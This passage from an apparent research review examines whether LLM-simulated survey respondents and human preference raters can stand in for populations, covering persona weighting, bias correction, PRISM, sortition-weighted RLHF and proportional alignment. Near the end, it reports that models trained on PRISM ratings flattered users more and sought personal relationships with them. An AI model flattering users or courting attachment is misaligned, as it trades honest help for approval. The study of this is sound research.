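Suchecki and Florès describe a similar result by Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), who measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers is from the nearest simulated set. All six models they tested did worse than drawing each answer independently from the real shares. This method needs the real answers to every question it simulates, so it can't replace proxies on a new question. But if a simulation can't beat it where the answers are known, there is little evidence that the simulation captures how opinions combine.

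### Why weights can't supply a missing combination

Suppose every persona in a pool either supports both stricter climate rules and stricter gun laws or opposes both. In the real population, 60% support the climate rules and 40% the gun laws. Each persona j gives the same answer to both questions, so d_j1 = d_j2, and therefore

w_1·d_11 + w_2·d_21 + … + w_J·d_J1 = w_1·d_12 + w_2·d_22 + … + w_J·d_J2

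for any weights at all. The two predicted shares are always equal, and the closest match is 50% on both. The target lies outside the pool's convex hull, but unlike in the earlier example, negative weights don't help either, because the equation holds for them too.

If the real shares are both 50%, equal weights match them exactly and hide the problem. The prediction can still be wrong on a held-out question that depends on how often people hold both opinions, such as whether to vote for a candidate who promises both.

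Real pools usually contain a few personas with mixed views, and a regression can give them more weight. But those few personas then determine the answers to every other question, as happened in the attempt to make an American pool match Hong Kong.

Bang and colleagues therefore changed the personas by giving each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and statements about its views, such as that it is noticeably more conservative on taxes than most people who share its general politics. They drew these traits at random, without using any individual's answers, and gave more departures from the party line to personas with less interest in politics.

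The departures have to be stable. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, also weakens the correlations, but then the same persona answers differently when asked twice. On one survey, people asked again ten days later moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time. Qwen's personas did so 15% to 18% of the time under the usual remedies and 7.4% of the time with the new traits. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at close to human consistency, personas with the new traits had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. With Qwen on the first survey, their error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative.

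The improvement did not extend to subjects that the personas left out. When the personas covered only three of the first survey's five subjects, correlations involving the other two were 1.53 times the human level, about the same as the 1.55 for ordinary personas. This is a serious limitation for proxies, because they are meant to answer questions that nobody anticipated when writing the personas.

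### Digital twins and dummy members

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, developed a weighting method close to P2P. Their proxies are digital twins, personas built from the data of particular real people. To these they add one dummy member for each answer option, which picks that option on every question. The prediction for option k is

predicted share of k = w_1·d_1k + w_2·d_2k + … + w_n·d_nk + π_k

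where π_k is the weight of the dummy that always picks k. All the weights are non-negative, and together they sum to one. If twins with a total weight of 0.8 all say yes to a question, and the "yes" and "no" dummies have weights of 0.05 and 0.15, the prediction is 85% yes.

The dummies supply answers that the twins rarely give and can correct a general tendency, such as choosing the first option too often. P2P's reference respondent partly does this, since it is equivalent to giving all the dummies the same weight. Dummies don't fix the problem with the pool in the climate and gun example, because a member who always says yes, or always says no, also gives the same answer to both questions.

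The method chooses the weights that minimise

average squared gap on the calibration questions + λ·(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²)

The penalty squares each twin's weight, which penalizes large weights disproportionately and so spreads weight over many twins instead of selecting a few. Weight on the dummies is not penalized, so as λ grows, weight moves from the twins to the dummies. At the extreme, every question gets the same predicted shares. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation.

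Fan and colleagues prove a bound on the error for a new question. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

coverage gap + mismatch among people + mismatch among twins + 1/√(m·S) + 1/√n

for m calibration questions, n twins, and S answers from each twin to each question. The coverage gap is how closely a reweighted population of twins, with the dummies, can match the real answers to the calibration questions. The mismatch terms concern a formula that calculates the answer to the new question from the answers to the calibration questions. One measures how far the formula misses for the real population and the other how far it misses for the twins, and the coefficients have to be the same for both.

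Only the last two terms shrink as the researcher adds twins, questions or repeated answers. The bound also assumes that the twins are independent draws from a larger population and that the new question is related to many calibration questions. Researchers can't calculate the mismatch among people in advance, because that would require the real answer to the new question. They can therefore use the theorem to understand what makes a prediction good, but not to determine whether a particular prediction is good.

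Weighting reduced four measures of discrepancy by 46% to 57% compared with unweighted twins in tests on MovieLens (film ratings) and OpinionQA (questions from Pew surveys). P2P's weights also roughly halved the typical error on the science survey. But unweighted proxies are a weak baseline, and copying a later survey's results worked better than P2P.

Fan and colleagues also predicted individuals' answers. They used the twins to learn how answers to a new question relate to answers to old ones, then applied that relationship to real people's old answers. For 500 MovieLens users and 250 films, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini simulating the twins, the correlation between predicted and real ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Putting the users' other ratings into the prompt instead raised it only to 0.41.

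On a second dataset, with 2,058 Americans and 123 questions, the best method improved the correlation for all 13 ways of building twins, by 11% to 417%. The largest gain was for a fine-tuned model, whose correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.30. This was the best result of the 13, but still weak.

These results show that simulated answers contain useful information about how questions relate, even when the answers are poor. They are consistent with the finding that those relationships are too strong. A prediction can achieve a high correlation by putting people in roughly the right order, so a model can exaggerate a real relationship and still score well. The same exaggeration does more harm when the model is predicting the population's shares.

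### How many people a model is worth

A researcher can generate any number of simulated answers, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use this problem to measure how well a model simulates respondents.

Suppose 40% of people say yes to a question, but 60% of simulated answers do. With k simulated answers, the usual 95% confidence interval extends on each side of 60% by

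1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / k)

At k = 23 the margin of error is 20 percentage points, and the interval just reaches the true figure. At k = 1,000 it is only 3 points, and the interval is far from the true figure. The simulation therefore justifies no more confidence than a poll of about 23 people would.

To find a suitable k for new questions, Huang and colleagues use calibration questions with known human results. They increase k as long as the intervals miss the observed results on no more than a set fraction of these questions. For 95% coverage, this fraction is 2.5% rather than 5%, because the observed results come from samples and an interval that misses the true value may still contain the observed one about half the time. They also widen all the intervals by a constant factor, because otherwise there may be no k that gives the right coverage.

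They compare a model to a call centre staffed by a limited number of randomly chosen people, where each query reaches one of them. Calling more often gives a better estimate of what the staff think, but no more information about the rest of the population. They prove that, under this assumption, their method approximately recovers the number of staff for yes/no questions.

The estimate of about 14 people for P2P was based on the average squared error, so a few very bad predictions could lower the estimate considerably. Huang and colleagues instead count how many questions the intervals miss, regardless of how far they miss by. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same model.

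Their coverage guarantee is weak when there are few calibration questions. If the human samples are large, the interval contains the true share with a probability of at least

1 − α − √(2/m)

where α is the intended miss rate and m is the number of calibration questions. With α = 5% and 100 questions, this is only 81%, and with 1,000 questions it is about 90%. The guarantee is also an average over questions drawn from the same source, so it doesn't apply to a new topic.

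Huang and colleagues tried the method on social opinions and school test questions, and found that the number varied substantially between models and subjects. An estimate from one survey therefore can't serve as a general rating of a model, and researchers need a new one for each kind of question.

### Spending a small number of human answers

A researcher who can ask 100 people the new question could instead use their answers to train the simulation, or to measure its error and subtract it. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on a national diet survey and two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. It used four small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

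The correction starts with simulated answers for a large group of people. For a separate, smaller group of n people, the researcher collects both simulated and real answers. Write ŷ for a simulated answer and y for a real one:

estimate = λ · (average ŷ over the large group) + average of (y − λ·ŷ) over the n people

Suppose 70% of the simulated answers for the large group are yes. Among the 100 people interviewed, 52% say yes, but the simulation gave 68% for the same people. If λ, the weight on the simulated answers, is 1, the estimate is 70% minus the 16-point gap, or 54%; if λ is 0, the estimate is the interview result alone, 52%. Krsteski and colleagues choose λ to minimise the estimated variance.

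The table shows averages over the three questions. Bias is the error as a percentage of the true mean, and the last column shows how many extra human answers the simulation was worth for every 100 collected.

| Simulation | Bias before correction | Bias after correction | Extra answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic conditioning | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0 |
| Personas based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9 |
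| Fine-tuned on earlier waves | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3 |

The correction removed most of the bias in every case, but mostly because of the 100 human answers. At best, for personas on the diet survey, the simulation added as much precision as 14 more human answers. Setting λ to 1, which relies fully on the simulation, made the estimates less precise than using the 100 human answers alone, equivalent to using only 57 to 68 of them.

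The gain is small because the simulated answers correlate only weakly with the real ones. If the large group is big enough, the variance of the estimate depends on the variance of y − λ·ŷ. The best λ reduces this to (1 − r²) times the variance of y, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers from the same people. The 100 human answers are then worth as much as 100/(1 − r²) human answers alone. This is about 109 when r = 0.28, the figure for Gemini in the European study. Doubling the value of the human answers would require a correlation of 0.71.

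Krsteski and colleagues conclude that researchers with a fixed budget should use most of the human answers for correction, rather than using all of them for fine-tuning, as is common. If they use every answer for training, they have none left to measure the remaining error.

This correction doesn't apply directly to P2P, because it compares simulated and real answers from the same people, and P2P's personas don't correspond to real individuals. The correction also requires human answers to the question being studied, which P2P doesn't use.

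### Korean media use

Kim and Cho asked whether a corrected simulation is better than the human answers used to correct it. This is the most important comparison for someone deciding whether to use proxies.

Kim and Cho drew about 8,000 Korean personas for each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE, an open model from the Korean company LG. The personas answered questions on eight digital services, such as YouTube and generative AI, and on eight attitudes towards technology. Kim and Cho compared these answers with those of 8,693 people interviewed in 2024 for the Korea Media Panel Survey.

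The simulated results were off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. Gemini's errors followed a stereotype about age, while K-EXAONE's fitted a general tendency to agree. Gemini's average signed error (overestimates positive, underestimates negative) varied by about 40 points across demographic groups, even without the teenage groups, which weren't comparable.

The problem lies mainly in how the models answer as these personas, since a wrong mix of ages or regions can't account for much of it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared official population figures for April 2026 with the set of a million personas that Kim and Cho drew from. The share of every group defined by sex, age and province was within 1.81 percentage points of the official share.

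Kim and Cho then used 30% of the real respondents to correct the simulation and tested the corrected version on the rest, dividing people into 14 groups by sex and age. The average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for K-EXAONE. But estimating each group's results directly from the same 30% of respondents, without the simulation, gave an error of 3.6 points.

The corrected simulation did better only when there were few real answers. Its advantage over the simple estimate disappeared somewhere between 430 and 1,730 responses. Its advantage over a shrinkage estimate, a stronger method that pulls the unreliable averages of small groups towards a more stable value, never exceeded 2.3 points and disappeared between 250 and 860 responses. Adding simulated answers to a shrinkage estimate improved it by at most 0.7 points.

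For one of the two models, the simulation also helped with groups that had no real respondents. The correction didn't work well when applied to the following year, and the previous year's real results predicted that year better.

### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model in these studies, gave some of the least humanlike results when Bang and colleagues tested it in October 2026 on the first of their surveys. Its answers on unrelated subjects correlated 4.65 times as strongly as people's, compared with 1.73 times for Qwen and 2.80 times for Gemma. Within each party, its answers had less than half the spread of people's answers.

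The set-up may explain part of this. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which could encourage consistency, and ran with little reasoning. But GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one question at a time in the European study and were still far too predictable. More reasoning may not help either. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 Pew test in which simulated answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

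Of the two models in the Korean study, the leading commercial one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an average error of about 17 points in 2024, compared with about 14 for K-EXAONE. No study gave successive versions of one model the same test, so gradual improvement remains possible.

RLHF may be one reason simulated respondents' answers vary too little. Suchecki and Florès point out that it reduces the variety of a model's output, but they did not test whether it causes the missing variation. Cao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since the small model predicted survey answers much better without instruction training than with it.

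The more varied personas that helped Qwen and Gemma were only partly successful with GPT-6.1-Sol. When a persona's description mentioned an unusual view on a subject, the model applied it to every question on that subject, so its answers to those questions were about twice as correlated as people's. After Bang and colleagues matched the results within each party, the more varied personas had a correlation error of 2.22, compared with 1.91 for the best simpler personas. The sampler without a language model had an error of 1.97 on the same survey.

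## People as proxies in the data that train AI systems

Simulated respondents are more consistent than real people, but developers can pay only a limited number of real people to rate a model's replies. Those ratings shape a model that many other people use, so the raters act as proxies for those users, even if nobody chose or weighted them for that purpose.

Few public datasets record who their raters were, which makes it hard to check whom those raters represent. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to address this. In late 2023, they used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. These included UK and US samples of about 300 people each, matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Most of the others came from 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number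 of participants. Everyone spoke English, and the full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they want from AI. Most then held six conversations with language models, including two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings.

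### Letting a small group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a decision in which a small group chooses one of the 21 models and everyone else has to use it. They drew a group at random from a national sample and found the model with the highest average rating in that group. In four versions, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. In three others, they drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over.

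They then measured welfare, meaning how well the chosen model suited the population, in two ways. One is the average rating the population gave the model. The other is how often people who were shown the model's reply to their opening message rated it highest. They calculated welfare for the whole national sample, and separately for people who weren't men, people who weren't white and people under 45. They repeated the draw many times for each way of forming the group to get a distribution of outcomes.

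They compared these distributions by checking for first-order stochastic dominance. One way of forming the group dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of welfare. In an invented example, groups of 100 pick a model with an average rating of at least 65 in 90% of draws, and groups of 10 do so in 70%. The larger groups dominate if they are also at least as likely to reach every other level.

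In the US sample, larger groups dominated smaller ones, and representative groups of 100 dominated groups of 100 men. Choices made by one section of the population also tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. However, groups of 100 white people seemed to dominate representative groups of 100 when Kirk and colleagues measured the welfare of the whole population, but people who weren't white did worse. An average can hide such a loss. If 70% of a population gains 2 points and 30% loses 3, the average still rises by half a point.

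The dominance results rank the samples but do not measure the loss in rating points. A rough calculation shows why ten people are too few. The average participant rated about 14 of the 21 models, so in a group of ten, only about seven people rated any given model. If individual ratings of a model typically differ from its average by 25 points, the mean of seven ratings has a typical error of about 9 points. In a group of 100, about 67 people rated each model, and the error falls to about 3 points.

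Even 100 people may not find the population's favourite model. In another analysis, of 1,246 participants from all countries, random groups of 100 spread their support fairly evenly over the ten leading models. A wrong choice matters little if those models are about equally popular. The simulation based on about 300 people also makes large groups look somewhat better than they would in practice, because it draws the groups from the same sample that it treats as the population.

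Members of a representative group still disagree, though. When the model that Americans chose most often was one of the four giving opening replies, it had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating. That beats the 25% expected from random choice, but people preferred another model's reply more than half the time. Preferences also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher in Africa.

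### Preferences that the available replies can't reveal

Raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much this matters for *Community Alignment*, a dataset they built at Meta and released in 2025. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and picked one of four replies to each.

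The researchers had prepared three of the replies to express different values. For some requests, one reply was traditional, one secular and one balanced. For others, the replies contrasted "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, with "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Political scientists have found that answers to the World Values Survey vary mainly along these two dimensions. The fourth reply was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model.

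Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, people's averages centred on the balanced position and spread widely in all directions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

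Chance probably accounts for part of the spread among people. About 70% of the requests concerned these two dimensions, so a person's score on each is based on only about seven choices. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared replies, scores would still typically have differed from the midpoint by about 0.15. But random picking wouldn't explain why the models' scores are so far to one side of the human average.

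The models' uniformity limits what ratings can reveal. When a model independently generated four replies to a request, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Suppose someone asks for help after a bereavement and all four replies are secular. A religious rater still has to choose one, and giving that rater more weight only increases the recorded support for a secular reply. The available replies limit the result much as the convex hull of a pool does.

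Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model for four replies that "represent diverse values", which raised the coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%. Standard training methods learned preferences for any of the four kinds of values much better from these replies than from PRISM's original ones, which came from 21 models.

They used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries, in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. These annotators are separate from the 15,000 survey respondents. At least ten of them judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can estimate how opinion divides on a particular request. But when opinion is evenly divided, an estimate from ten random raters has a typical error of about 16 percentage points.

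### A public constitution

Developers can also ask people for principles instead of ratings, as Anthropic did in its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes the experiment's panel as about 1,000 US adults, recruited to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used an online interface to propose rules for an AI system and vote on other people's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical participant voted on only a small part of the list.

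The process produced a constitution of 75 clauses, which Anthropic's researchers used to align a language model. Developers usually write these principles themselves, so the panel took over an important part of their work. But a model still had to interpret each clause when it graded replies. Two replies can both seem to follow a principle such as being helpful, and the principle alone doesn't determine which one the panel would have preferred.

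### What people call important and what they reward

PRISM lets researchers compare people's stated priorities with their ratings. In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 participants and 29,347 of the replies to opening messages. Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. Chen and colleagues chose a measurable feature of the text for each quality. For example, they measured safety by words and phrases that express caution, and factual content by the number of figures and names per 100 words.

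They then tested whether people who placed more importance on a quality also gave higher ratings to replies that scored higher on its measure. Across the seven qualities, the average effect was only 0.09 points on a scale of 1 to 100, with a standard error of 0.08. This is the extra credit a reply gets for scoring one standard deviation above the others on a quality's measure when the rater's relative priority for that quality is one standard deviation higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.25, so the true average could be zero.

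By comparison, several concrete features had large effects on everyone's ratings:

| Feature of the reply | Change in rating per standard deviation | Related quality in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the request | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Words expressing caution | +0.05 | Safety |

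These associations come from comparing replies to the same message, adjusting for the other features, which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. They don't prove that people like length for its own sake, since longer replies may also contain more information.

Most of the text measures were poor, so the near-zero average doesn't show that people's stated priorities are unrelated to their ratings. The density of figures and names, for example, had almost no relation to how factual people thought a reply was. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each quality through other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the reply. With this measure, people who said they valued creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative, and other priorities were tested the same way. The average effect was 0.93 points and clearly different from zero.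 It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

The result makes it harder to turn survey answers into training targets, because training requires judgments about particular replies. Even if a weighted pool perfectly reproduces the public's answers about which qualities matter, a developer still has to decide what makes a reply factual or safe, and the obvious ways to measure those qualities in the text may miss what people have in mind. The survey also had no question about length, so the developer could not have used it to decide how long replies should be. In terms of the earlier example with four respondents, ratings are a new question that the calibration questions hardly constrain.

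More concrete questions might help. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. But knowing people's priorities did not improve predictions of which reply they would prefer. A single model fitted to pooled ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly for people left out of the fitting. Adding written feedback from a person's other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

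*PEBS* (2026) reports a similar figure for a reward model trained on the ratings of 1,113 PRISM participants. When tested on 278 other participants, the model ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters can therefore stand in for people who gave no ratings, but only to a limited extent.

### Training on one group's ratings

The effect of choosing different raters depends on how much the differences between them carry over into the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training separate copies of the same models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated replies to gender-related requests on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

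Men found the replies less toxic than women did, and conservatives and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants did, respectively. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reward model. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

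Replies from models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than replies from models trained on men's. Replies scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and when they were trained on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore had a measurable but modest effect on the models.

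GPT-4o-mini scored these replies, and nobody asked the members of a group whether they preferred the model trained on that group's ratings. The results therefore show that the models behave differently, but not which group each model would please. Black participants had judged the original replies more emotionally aware than white participants had, so they might also judge the model trained on their ratings more favourably than GPT-4o-mini did.

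How disagreement was handled had larger effects. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. Keeping all their ratings reduced toxicity scores by 24 points from the untrained models, compared with 16 points for using the majority rating and 4 for using only unanimous ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping only unanimous ratings also discards most of the data, so part of the difference may come from having fewer examples.

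### Giving raters weights

Developers can weight annotators to match the population instead of choosing one group. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) weights annotators by post-stratification, then copies their annotations in proportion to the weights. If people over 60 make up 30% of the population but 15% of the annotators, each of their annotations gets a weight of 2 and appears twice.

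Sana and colleagues tried both a small panel and weights on PRISM. They chose the panel by lot, a method called sortition that some countries use for citizens' assemblies. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They then used an algorithm to construct a lottery over panels that meet the quotas, making the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible. The drawn panel had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. This is a form of sparse weighting, with a weight of 1/145 for each panel member and zero for everyone else, but it matches people's traits and not their answers.

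The other version keeps all the raters and weights each one by the chance of being drawn. Let π_i be that chance for rater i, L_i the model's average training error on that rater's preferences, and k the panel size. The average error over all possible panels is then

(1/k) · (π_1·L_1 + π_2·L_2 + … + π_n·L_n)

because rater i belongs to a fraction π_i of the panels. Training with these weights therefore has the same objective as training on a panel, averaged over the lottery.

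Sana and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's preferences, the weighted preferences, the unweighted preferences of all the raters, and the preferences of 230 people from PRISM's US sample. To compare the versions, they wrote 40 questions with GPT-5.2's help for each of the 75 clauses in Anthropic's public constitution, then had GPT-5.2 rank the answers by how well they followed the clause. The panel version beat the unweighted version in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted version beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%.

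Representation doesn't easily explain this gap, since the panel and the weights have the same objective on average. Sana and colleagues trained every version for the same number of steps, so the model saw each of the panel's 5,737 preference pairs about 20 times and each of the full dataset's 57,750 pairs twice. The versions with the fewest pairs did best. The order stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training so that the total changes to the models were similar. But they didn't train a version on 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the panel's make-up. They also drew only one panel, so chance may have affected the result.

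The weighted version is a fairer test because it uses the same pairs as the unweighted one. But Sana and colleagues changed two things at once, since they also gave prolific raters no extra influence. Although the panel was matched to US traits, only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from the UK.

### Giving answers in proportion to opinion

A model can fail to reflect a large minority's preferences even if its raters represent the population perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% another, a model trained only to earn the highest predicted reward gives the first reply every time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead aim for a model that gives each reply roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best.

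Ratings usually show only which of two replies people prefer, and this doesn't determine how many people have each favourite. Consider two invented populations that rank replies A, B and C:

| Ranking, best first | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | 25% |
| B, A, C | 35% | 55% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 20% |

In each of two populations, 45% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C. But A is the favourite of 45% of people in the first population and 25% in the second. No method that uses only pairwise comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

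The comparisons do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is A prefers it to both B and C, so A's share of favourites can't be larger than its support in its worst comparison. Writing u for this limit,

u_A = min(45%, 80%) = 45%

u_B = min(55%, 80%) = 55%

u_C = min(20%, 20%) = 20%

Kim and colleagues make each reply's probability proportional to its limit. The limits add up to 120%, so dividing each by 120% gives probabilities of 37.5% for A, 45.8% for B and 16.7% for C. Without its usual penalty for diverging from the original model, standard RLHF would always give B, although 65% of the first population has a different favourite.

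Since no true share exceeds its limit, the method gives each reply with a probability of at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the share of people whose favourite it is. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. With two replies, the limits equal the true shares, so the match is exact. The guarantee can be weak when there are many replies. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M replies, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the true shares for every population, which is 10% for 20 replies.

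The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If a share w of the population truly favours one reply over all others, that group can't raise the reply's probability above (1 + w)/2. For a group of 20%, this worst-case limit is 60%, and in many cases the limit is lower.

Proportional answers please fewer people on average. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF always recommended the same film, which people preferred to a random one 78% of the time. For the proportional method's recommendations, the figure was 60%, but each film's share of recommendations was at least 49% of its share of first choices. Developers can adjust a setting to choose a compromise between the two.

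Their tests on a language model were less conclusive. GPT-4.1, rather than a human panel, supplied the preferences. The tests compared how often the model gave each type of reply with that type's share of favourites. For writing style, the lowest ratio of frequency to share was 0.50 with the proportional method and 0.38 with DPO. For level of expertise, the lowest ratios were 0.14 and 0.13, respectively.

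### Asking people to judge the trained model

Two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries for *PRISM-X*, to try models trained on PRISM. The researchers had trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled, unweighted ratings, and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants compared these with the ordinary version of Llama and with one that received a written description of the participant, without knowing which model was which.

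| Model | Chosen after one reply | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. This is encouraging for using proxies, because a model that combined many people's judgments served individuals almost as well as one that also used their own. But Kirk and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same number of ratings from a narrower group, so the experiment doesn't show that the diversity of the raters produced the gain.

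Part of this advantage may reflect the length of the replies. The first replies of the two models trained on ratings were about 50 characters longer than ordinary Llama's. Across all the models, each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose the reply. At that rate, 50 extra characters would correspond to about 25% higher odds, compared with the 31% advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings.

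The training also made the models flatter users more and seek a personal relationship with them more, by about half a point each on scales from 1 to 10. Participants rated replies with these traits higher. A more representative set of raters might not prevent this, because the model would still learn whatever most people rate highly in a short conversation.

No published study appears to have trained a model on a sparsely weighted pool and then had the target population judge it. Wang and colleagues matched survey results but did not train a model on their weighted proxies. Sana and colleagues trained on a small representative panel, but GPT-5.2 judged the results. In *PRISM-X*, people judged the models, but the training did not weight the raters, and the judges were some of those same raters. A full test would need a model trained on the weighted pool, another trained on an equally large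 random group of raters, and a new sample of the population to compare them without knowing which is which. The judging need not be expensive, since 530 people would cost about £5,500 before recruitment fees at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid for sessions averaging 52 minutes.

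## Whether matching a population's answers amounts to representing it

A weighted pool that reproduced all of a population's survey results, including those on held-out questions, would be an excellent substitute for a poll. Whether it would also represent the population depends on how someone wants to use the results and on what representation requires beyond accuracy.

### What the totals leave out

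Take two questions about an AI assistant: whether it should remember earlier conversations, and whether it should give medical advice. Here are two invented populations:

| | Yes to both | Yes to memory only | Yes to medical advice only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Population 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In both populations, 50% say yes to each question, so a developer who sees only the published shares can't tell the populations apart. If the developer builds an assistant that has a memory and gives medical advice, half of the first population get what they want on both questions and the other half on neither, while everyone in the second gets what they want on one. If the assistant has a memory but gives no medical advice, everyone in the first population gets what they want on one question, while half of the second get what they want on both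 and the other half on neither. A developer who wants everyone to get what they want on at least one question should therefore build different assistants for the two populations.

The shares do settle the average. If p_1 and p_2 are the shares of people who agree with the developer's choice on each question, the average number of wishes granted is p_1 + p_2, which is 1 here whatever the developer does. How unequally the wishes are spread also depends on p_12, the share who agree with both choices:

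variance = p_1(1−p_1) + p_2(1−p_2) + 2(p_12 − p_1·p_2)

For the assistant that does both things, p_12 is 0.5 and the variance is 1 in the first population, and both are 0 in the second.

The same gap can change the result of a vote. Suppose two of five people say yes to all three of some questions, and each of the other three says yes to a different one. Each question then gets three yes answers out of five, so the majority answer is yes every time. But three of the five people disagree with two of those three decisions, so in a vote between "yes to all" and "no to all", "no to all" would win by three votes to two. Philosophers call this case Anscombe's paradox, after Elizabeth Anscombe. In another group of five, three people might say yes to everything and two no to everything. The shares are again 60% on each question, but "yes to all" wins.

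If the pollster publishes joint answers, fitting the weights to them as well would partly solve the problem. But a survey with 129 questions has 8,256 pairs of questions, so a researcher would have to choose which ones matter. Relying on the pool for the joint answers is risky because simulated respondents' opinions are too strongly correlated, which could make the second population look like the first.

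This matters when one system, law or set of rules has to settle several questions at once for the same people, but not when someone only wants to know how many people favour a memory.

### Letting each person's weight go to the nearest proxy

A weighted pool is fitted to totals. Proxy voting is an older way to give a few people everyone's weight, in which people who don't vote hand their votes to someone who does. In *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) analysed a version in which a few active voters turn up at random and everyone else picks the active voter whose position is closest to their own. They asked whether the result comes closer to what the whole population would have decided.

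For example, suppose employees have to choose how much to save for their pensions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their views are spread evenly over the scale. Three of them come to the meeting.

| Active voter's position | Part of the scale closest to this voter | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 4 to 10 | 60% |

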